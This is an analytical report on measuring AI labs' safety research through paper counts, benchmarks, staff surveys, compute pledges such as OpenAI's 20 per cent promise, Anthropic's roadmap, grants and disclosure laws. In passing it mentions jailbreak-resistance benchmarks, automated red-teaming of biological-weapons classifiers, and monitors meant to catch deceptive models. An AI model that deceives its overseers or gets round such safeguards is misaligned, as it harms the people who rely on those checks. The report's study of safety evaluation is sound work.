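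There are also strong reasons not to publish everything. An exploit can do damage as soon as someone posts it, while a defence may take months to spread. Companies fear that outside assessors will pass proprietary information to competitors. A lab might also search less hard for weaknesses if it had to publish every one it found, which would make its models less safe even if it published more papers.

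Labs can usually justify withholding particular details that would help attackers, such as the exact steps of an exploit, though often only until they have fixed the problem. The danger from attackers rarely justifies hiding that a failure happened or how serious it was. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a safety finding, because the company benefits while its users and the public bear much of the risk. The hardest cases involve architecture, where a single detail can be both a valuable secret and the reason a model is difficult to oversee.

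Outside assessors can partly make up for what labs leave unpublished, since they can see confidential work and report on the dangers. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine parts of its safety work. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

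Under its terms, Apollo can also publish what it learns by talking to staff, but only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers still won't see the missing evidence, but they will know it exists, whereas they couldn't have known about a paper that a company's reviewers quietly blocked.

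## How far can a paper count be trusted?

A paper count can mislead because labs keep some research secret, and also because counters make mistakes about the papers that labs do publish. Some of these mistakes are large enough to reverse a conclusion, so readers need to know roughly how wrong a count can be. Researchers have measured several of these mistakes, mostly on collections much larger than the 80 papers in the 2024 hand count.

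### Search rules and definitions

Any search returns some papers that don't belong and misses some that do. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) identified papers that use AI by searching for typical phrases, then checked samples by hand. It estimated that 83 per cent of the papers found did use AI, and that the search found about 87 per cent of all the papers that did. If the 2024 hand count missed papers at the same rate, the true total would be about 92 instead of 80.

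Papers on AI safety are harder to find by keyword than papers on AI, because many safety terms are ordinary words. If the language model that Strauss and colleagues used judged correctly, most of the papers they found with a safety word were not about safety. Missed papers also tend to be concentrated in particular subjects. For example, the first version of the 2024 count left out human feedback, among other subjects.

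The definition of safety can affect a paper count more than the search does. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, picked out papers containing at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check them. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences to find out how safety research treats harm to Black people, and compared the results with Roytburg and Miller's. Of the 1,882 papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's method gave that label to only 27 per cent. It put most of the others under general machine learning or reliability, a separate category that includes the robustness of narrow systems.

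Roytburg and Miller used an older, wider definition of safety, while Silva used the narrower one found in labs' safety frameworks, and neither study was wrong. Someone comparing labs with their own frameworks has good reason to prefer the narrow definition. But the two studies' safety totals can't be compared with each other, even when both cover the same conferences.

### Labels and the models that assign them

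Sorting papers into topics adds further error, which matters most in small categories. Silva had a second language model, from a different developer, repeat the sorting on a sample. The two models agreed on a paper's broad topic group 85 per cent of the time. If 15 per cent of the labels in the 2024 count were doubtful, that would be 12 papers, more than the 11 in its seven smallest research areas combined. Delaney and colleagues sorted by hand and may have done better, but changing a few labels would be enough to reorder those seven areas.

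Giving each paper only one main label hides work on dangers that several kinds of research address. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's study, one is mainly about biological risk and two are mainly about control. Another 422 are about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 124 are about safeguards. A paper on stopping a chatbot from giving advice on bioweapons would probably be in one of those two groups. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks the field cites in making its case to the public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. The labels probably explain part of that result. Some of the rest comes from leaving out preprints and company reports, where labs publish much of their testing for these risks.

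The instructions given to a model also affect the total. Silva's first pass through the titles and abstracts found 3,172 safety papers. A second pass, with much longer instructions, removed papers that mentioned safety only as a side issue and left 2,182. The first total was 45 per cent higher than the second.

Agreement between two models can also look better than it is. Silva's two models agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper's main aims included safety or ethics. But the first model had passed 77 per cent of the papers, and two models that each passed 77 per cent at random would agree 65 per cent of the time. One of the researchers read every abstract on which the models disagreed, but this check couldn't catch papers that both models had got wrong.

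Those models had the papers' abstracts, but in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke gave Gemini only titles, so its labels are probably less reliable.

### Is human feedback safety research?

Critics dispute whether all 31 papers on human feedback in the 2024 count are safety research. Removing them all would raise interpretability's share of the count from 24 to 39 per cent.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to settle such questions by measurement. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They ranked the models by that score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings were identical, and a negative one means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. For comparison,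 the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

| Property | Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Matching people's preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Matching people's preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 89% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% |
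| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy test | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP, three subjects | −81% to −88% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested mostly tracked general capability. It uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress on safety. The preference benchmarks and the scalable-oversight benchmark measure things that the 2024 count would have put under human feedback, so the result supports critics who thought that category too generous.

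The result is weaker evidence about individual papers. Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas many researchers test a method by comparing the same model before and after applying it. A paper that does this can show a real safety gain on a benchmark where scores also rise with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would help, but argue that later researchers tend to drop such rules. They also think safety researchers should work on problems that scaling alone won't solve. That is a reasonable way to choose a project, but it doesn't show that work on other problems has no safety value.

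*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Models' scores on a general knowledge test correlated strongly with their balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which covers both safe and unsafe records (0.71), but only weakly with their accuracy at recognising safe records as safe (0.16). The same benchmark can therefore look like a test of capability or of something else, depending on how researchers score it.

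"Safety" is also probably not a single quantity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability ranked models in similar orders, while those meant to test the same safety property often did not. The paper warned that this doesn't prove the safety benchmarks are badly made, since safety concepts may have several dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed results from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three separate abilities. One of them, strictness in refusing requests, was almost unrelated to truthfulness. A count of safety papers may therefore combine work on properties that don't improve together.

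### Long projects, short notes and shared papers

Finke thought the biggest fault of his own analysis was that it counted every publication equally. In an invented example, one team publishes three papers that each took eight people two years, and another publishes twelve notes that each took two people two weeks. The second team has four times as many publications, but it did less than one person-year of work, while the first did 48.

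Weighting papers by number of authors, as Finke suggested, would give each team a score of 24, because the weighting reflects how many people worked on a paper but not how long they spent on it.

Joint authorship causes a smaller error. When Strauss and colleagues recounted the same papers using fractional authorship, the companies' share of the study's safety papers rose from 33 to 37 per cent.

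### What a zero can prove

Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control among the 80. If each paper had an independent 3.7 per cent chance of being about control, the chance of none would be 0.963⁸⁰, or about 5 per cent. One could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the underlying share was no higher than about 3.7 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the 80 papers are a random sample from a larger pool, but Delaney and colleagues meant them to be a full list of the papers that met their rules. A full list has no sampling error, and its share of control papers was zero. The 3.7 per cent limit is useful only for judging how inclined the labs were to write such papers. It can't be extended to unpublished research, because labs don't choose at random what to withhold.

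Even as an estimate of inclination, the 3.7 per cent limit is too low if some papers are not independent of one another, as when a team follows one study with another. If the 80 papers came from only 40 independent projects, the limit would be 7.2 per cent.

Small differences between areas need the same caution. The 2024 count has 31 papers on human feedback and 19 on interpretability. If each of those 50 papers had been equally likely to fall in either area, a split at least that uneven would happen about 12 per cent of the time. Wang, Han and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared a small number of models. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records on the R-Judge benchmark tended to comply more with harmful requests, a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

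Search errors can also produce zeros. If a search has a 50% chance of finding each paper, independently of the others, it will miss all three papers on a subject one time in eight. But one rule often excludes several related papers at once, as happened with DeepMind's research on groups of agents in the 2024 count.

Silva used a different method to test a count of zero. None of the 2,182 safety papers in the study named Black or African-diaspora communities. The study gives an upper limit of 0.18 per cent, which allows for sampling error but not for classification mistakes. Silva's definitions also made a zero more likely, because they put most research on social bias under ethics. So Silva also looked at all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their label, and found that only three described the racial harm in the language of safety. An outsider could test an empty row in a count of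 lab papers the same way, by searching the whole list for that danger regardless of label.

### What silence implies

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has a research programme on some danger, then finds no paper from the lab on that danger. How much the outsider should lower that estimate depends on how often such programmes produce a visible paper. The numbers below are illustrative.

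Suppose 100 of 200 labs have a programme. If a programme produces a visible paper 90 per cent of the time, 10 of those 100 labs will have no visible paper, and neither will the 100 labs without a programme. The chance that a lab with no visible paper has a programme is then 10 in 110, or about 9 per cent. If a programme produces a visible paper only 30 per cent of the time, 70 labs with programmes will have no visible paper, and the chance rises to 70 in 170, or about 41 per cent.

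The count also depends on how many of the published papers the search finds. If 90 per cent of programmes publish but the search finds only half of the papers, an outsider will see a paper from 45 per cent of programmes.

| Chance that the outsider sees a paper if a programme exists | Chance of a programme after silence, starting from 50% | Chance of a programme after silence, starting from 80% |
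|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
| 45% | 35% | 69% |
| 30% | 41% | 74% |

The last column fits a danger that the lab tests for under its safety framework, because the outsider has reason to expect a programme on it before looking for papers. If the lab also publishes little of its work on the subject, finding no papers should hardly change the outsider's mind.

A lack of published papers is therefore stronger evidence of neglect in interpretability, where labs have less reason for secrecy, than in robustness. Delaney and colleagues conclude that companies may neglect robustness even less than its ten papers suggest. The share of research that labs publish in each area is unknown, so an outsider should check whether a conclusion holds under several assumed shares.

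### Shares and citations

Finke's analysis raised the possibility that a topic's share of papers can fall even when the amount of work on it doesn't, and Silva's collection contains a clear example. The share of safety papers on interpreting and understanding models fell from 56 per cent in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025. But the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so the number on this topic grew from about 19 to more than 400.

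A steady share can hide growth in the same way. The number of ethics papers at the ten conferences almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, but ethics stayed at between 5 and 7 per cent of all papers because the conferences were also growing. A reader who saw only the share might think that interest in ethics had stalled, and the totals alone don't show that the rest of the field grew almost as fast. A careful report gives both figures, though neither measures spending.

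Researchers sometimes use citations to allow for quality, but people cite a paper for many reasons, including to criticise it or to say which test they used. TruthfulQA can gain a citation whenever a developer reports a score on it, even though Ren and colleagues found that the score mostly reflects general capability. A safeguard that prevents harm for years may attract few citations because it works inside one company's product.

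Citations can also go mostly to papers that aren't about safety. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, the companies' nine papers on finance had 1,748 citations, slightly more than the universities' 36 papers, although few of the finance papers had the safety label. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, which favours subjects that were popular several years ago.

### When AI systems write the papers

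A paper count gives some indication of effort because a paper usually takes people months to produce, but that connection is weakening. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web. A count of safety papers would include none of them, but 722 is nine times the 2024 hand count and almost six times the number of publications on the Future of Life Institute's list for all nine companies since 2023.

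If a lab could produce safety papers at a tenth of that scale, it could add 72 to its total in one day. The count would then depend on how much computing power the lab used and how many of the papers it was willing to post. People would still have to read the papers and decide which were correct and which mattered.

Checking results would be harder in safety research than in mathematics. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A proof checker can't establish that a monitor will catch a deceptive model. Researchers have to test that by experiment, and others may need access to the lab's models to repeat the test.

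People counting papers could exclude those written by AI, but it would be hard to decide which papers qualify. Silva used AI models to sort the papers and Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, edit text and help review code. The researchers say they checked everything and take responsibility for it. Fractional authorship wouldn't solve the problem either. If two employees of a lab are the only named authors, the lab gets full credit whether they spent a year on the paper or an afternoon checking a model's draft.

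A more useful count might include only results that outside researchers have reproduced. It would be much smaller and take much longer to compile, but a lab couldn't increase it just by generating more text.

### Would labs publish to the measure?

Ren and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. A lab judged on its number of safety papers could raise the number without doing more research. Larkfield, the invented lab with ten papers, could reach 17 by splitting four of them into two papers each and relabeling three product papers as safety research.

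Research can be relabelled as safety work without dishonesty. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. They also blame public relations and researchers' efforts to appeal to funders. One of their examples is BBQ Disambiguated, a test that mostly measures a model's ability to answer questions. Its creators included it for comparison with their real test of bias, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety measure, which Ren and colleagues call a mistake.

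Scoring rules can also reward work with little content. Wang, Han and colleagues found that a program that answered "unsafe" to every question on R-Judge would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A plain paper count has the same weakness because every extra paper adds to the total, however little it contains.

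For now, labs have little to gain from padding their lists of papers, because research probably makes up only a small part of a company's grade in the AI Safety Index, and the reviewers can also look at the papers themselves. Labs would have more reason to pad them if a regulator or a large customer required a minimum number of papers.

Labs trying to raise their scores might release useful studies they would otherwise have kept private, which would help other researchers. If labs knew that outsiders were looking for papers on particular dangers, a lack of papers on one of those dangers would also be stronger evidence that a lab had done no work on it. But labs might favour subjects that are quick and safe to publish, and neglect work that needs years or has to stay partly secret. A grader could reduce that risk by reading a sample of papers and giving credit for unpublished work that independent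 assessors have examined.

### Which uses are sound?

These uses of a paper count run from the most reliable to the least:

1. Showing that a lab has worked on a subject. One relevant paper is enough, and later corrections to the count are unlikely to overturn it.
2. Finding research to read. A list with a few wrong labels is still a good starting point for a student or a funder.
3. Comparing very large and very small research areas under the same rules. Interpretability has 19 papers in the 2024 count, more than the seven smallest areas put together, and modest errors in sorting would not change that.
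4. Following one lab over time. This works if the search rules stay the same, the lab keeps publishing in the same places, and the counter reports totals as well as shares. AI-written papers will make it less reliable.
5. Treating an empty row as a sign of neglect. It is a good reason to question a lab, but it is strong evidence only where labs normally publish their work and the search would have found it.
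6. Ranking labs by their totals. Differences in what they call a paper, where they post it and how they share credit can easily outweigh differences in effort.
7. Estimating how much a lab spends on safety, or how much its research has reduced risk. A paper count measures neither, and a larger or more accurate one would have the same limitation.

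## What other evidence shows where a lab's safety effort goes?

Safety research mostly uses researchers' time and computing power, and labs rarely publish figures for either. Outsiders have to work from a survey, journalists' sources, goals with deadlines, grants to other organisations and the documents that laws require.

### Safety staff

For the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the name, mission and approximate number of full-time technical staff of each team that works mainly on technical safety research. It also asked them to separate immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks, from longer-term research, such as interpretability. Of the five companies that replied, only Z.ai gave staff numbers.

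| Company | Safety teams named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | Not given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Not given |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | Not given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | No answer shown |

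Z.ai's answers also show why a headcount needs a fixed definition. In the Winter 2025 survey, the company reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. In 2026 it counted only its Safety Center, whose work it described as immediate product safety. Z.ai may have cut its safety staff, or it may have stopped counting people who train models. Either way, the survey's only staff number doesn't cover longer-term research.

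OpenAI's list grew from seven entries to eight between the two editions, with the addition of Preparedness. The company had published its Preparedness Framework well before the earlier survey, so the new entry may not reflect any new hiring.

Nobody outside the companies checks these answers, and even honest answers could mislead. The institute asked companies to count each person once, under their main team, so a researcher who splits the week equally between training models and studying deception would add one person to the safety total or none, depending on which team employs them. A lab that spreads its safety researchers across other teams would appear to have fewer of them than a lab that keeps them together. OpenAI described a change of this kind in May 2024, when it closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term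 safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams. That may be a sensible way to organise research, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell how many people are doing this work.

Journalists sometimes get numbers that companies don't publish. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) put the Superalignment team at about 25 people when it closed. That figure leaves out OpenAI's other safety teams. Zeki Data's figures on hiring at Google DeepMind are too broad, since they cover AI researchers and engineers of every kind.

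### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this effort.

Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike had left and the team no longer existed. About six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. They said OpenAI gave the team far less in its quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been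 "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the shortage began before the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Five US senators then wrote to OpenAI, asking first whether it planned to honour the pledge. Senator Schatz's office published the letter as *Letter to OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the pledge, which it said had always applied to safety work across the company and not to one team, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman repeated this in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, promising at least 20 per cent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company".

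The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's reading, because it called the Superalignment team the company's main research bet but expected many teams to contribute. However, it reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could also include filters for today's chatbots. Altman's version also dropped the words "secured to date". Taken literally, he was promising a fifth of a growing total, while the original pledge covered a fixed amount. If OpenAI later had ten times as much compute as in July 2023, the original pledge would equal only 2 per cent of the new total.

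One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI also never told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarised. According to Tech Brew, they reported that the Superalignment team got only about 1 to 2 per cent of compute, on the oldest hardware. A company that adopted the slowest schedule could have given the same share and claimed to be on track until July 2027, so the pledge gives outsiders little way to check progress before then. Still, most readers would call it a broken promise, and it is difficult to see how a team that no longer exists could receive the rest.

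Current financial figures don't show how much labs spend on safety. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has broken down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, with no separate category for safety. In another analysis, it estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, less than 10 per cent of it on the final training runs for its models. Safety experiments would be part of the rest. A fifth of the $5 billion would be $1 billion, and 1 per cent would be $50 million, so an auditor with access to the records could easily tell whether a promise to spend a fifth on safety had been kept.

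The auditor would still need a definition of safety. If a lab counted all its training on human feedback as safety work, it could reach 20 per cent without starting any new projects. Safety subjects also need different amounts of compute. Interpretability researchers can often work on small models, so a lab that moved people into interpretability could use less safety compute without reducing its safety effort.

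### Goals that outsiders can score later

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, mostly with deadlines. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the goals as non-binding and says Anthropic added the roadmap and regular risk reports to compensate for changes such as dropping its commitment to pause. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's "public goals" are not commitments. Anthropic says it may change the goals but will try not to make one less ambitious simply because it can't meet it.

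The advantage of the roadmap is that Anthropic keeps an archive of old goals and a dated log of changes. A reader can compare what the company promised in spring with what it claimed in autumn:

| Goal | Deadline | Anthropic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Build a way of attacking its safeguards that outperforms its bug bounties | 1 January 2027 | Met early, October 2026 |
| Complete the first phase of two "moonshot" security projects | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", October 2026 |
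| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to an entry dated 8 July |
| Make its checks that Claude follows its constitution more systematic | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired, October 2026 |

Anthropic gives the most evidence for the red-teaming goal. It compared its automated attacker with the best human submission on eight questions from the bounties, against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated attacker won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. This is strong evidence if the scoring was fair, but Anthropic did the scoring and had not yet published the longer account it planned. The test also covered only biological weapons, while the goal Anthropic described in May was a method for red-teaming its systems in general.

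The moonshot goal is harder to score. Ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to free resources for more routine security improvements. In October it said it had built prototypes of a research environment isolated from outside networks, mainly to learn how much the isolation would slow its staff. It had not focused on the physical security that a real version would need. For the other project, it built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights. "Broadly achieved" may be a fair description of both projects, but outsiders can't inspect the prototypes.

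Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, and the roadmap's goal for it was the closest the roadmap came to research on misalignment. Anthropic said it had published alignment assessments that used interpretability, and had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. Its planned review of training data had found nothing that existing checks missed, so it stopped doing the review routinely. The company then removed the goal while it considered what should replace it. None of the five goals with deadlines in the October roadmap is on alignment. Anthropic still publishes a great deal of alignment research, but a reader who relied only on the roadmap would think it had stopped.

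Anthropic decides whether it has met each goal. It also redacts parts of the public roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. All its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full version, so staff are better placed than outsiders to notice if Anthropic judges its progress too generously. A lab can also do well on such a list by choosing easy goals, so a missed or modified goal is more informative than a met one. Anthropic deserves some credit for recording where it fell short.

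### Money for outside research

A grant is easier to confirm than a headcount because the recipient also knows about it. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, is the clearest recent example. The sum is significant for academic researchers but equals only 0.15 per cent of what Epoch estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

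OpenAI listed other grants in its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute. It budgeted $2 million for independent research on AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 applications, which works out to less than $2,000 per application. It also runs a grant programme for cybersecurity research.

OpenAI's answers also cite a far larger figure, but it is harder to interpret. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, has initially committed $25 billion to two areas, curing disease and "AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Resilience was to be a core focus, including independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The answer doesn't divide the money between medicine and resilience, or between research and other work, so the full $25 billion can't be counted as safety spending.

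Google DeepMind's fund for multi-agent safety is worth up to $10 million, but that includes money from several partners, so the lab's own share is smaller. The fund is still evidence that the lab is interested in multi-agent safety, even though a count of its own papers would show little work on the subject.

### What the law requires labs to publish

New disclosure laws in California and New York cover risks and safeguards, but not how much a lab spends on research. California's SB 53 requires frameworks and risk summaries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state.

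Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter send regulators a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, and publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce risks. Under the code, a company's management should also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money and computing power, but the company does not have to publish the amounts.

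None of the three requires a lab to disclose how many safety researchers it has or what share of its compute goes to safety. They could still make voluntary promises more binding. OpenAI made its 20 per cent pledge in a blog post, and no regulator could enforce it. Under California's law, a lab that wrote a similar pledge into its framework might have to keep it or openly revise it, which gives labs a reason to leave such numbers out.
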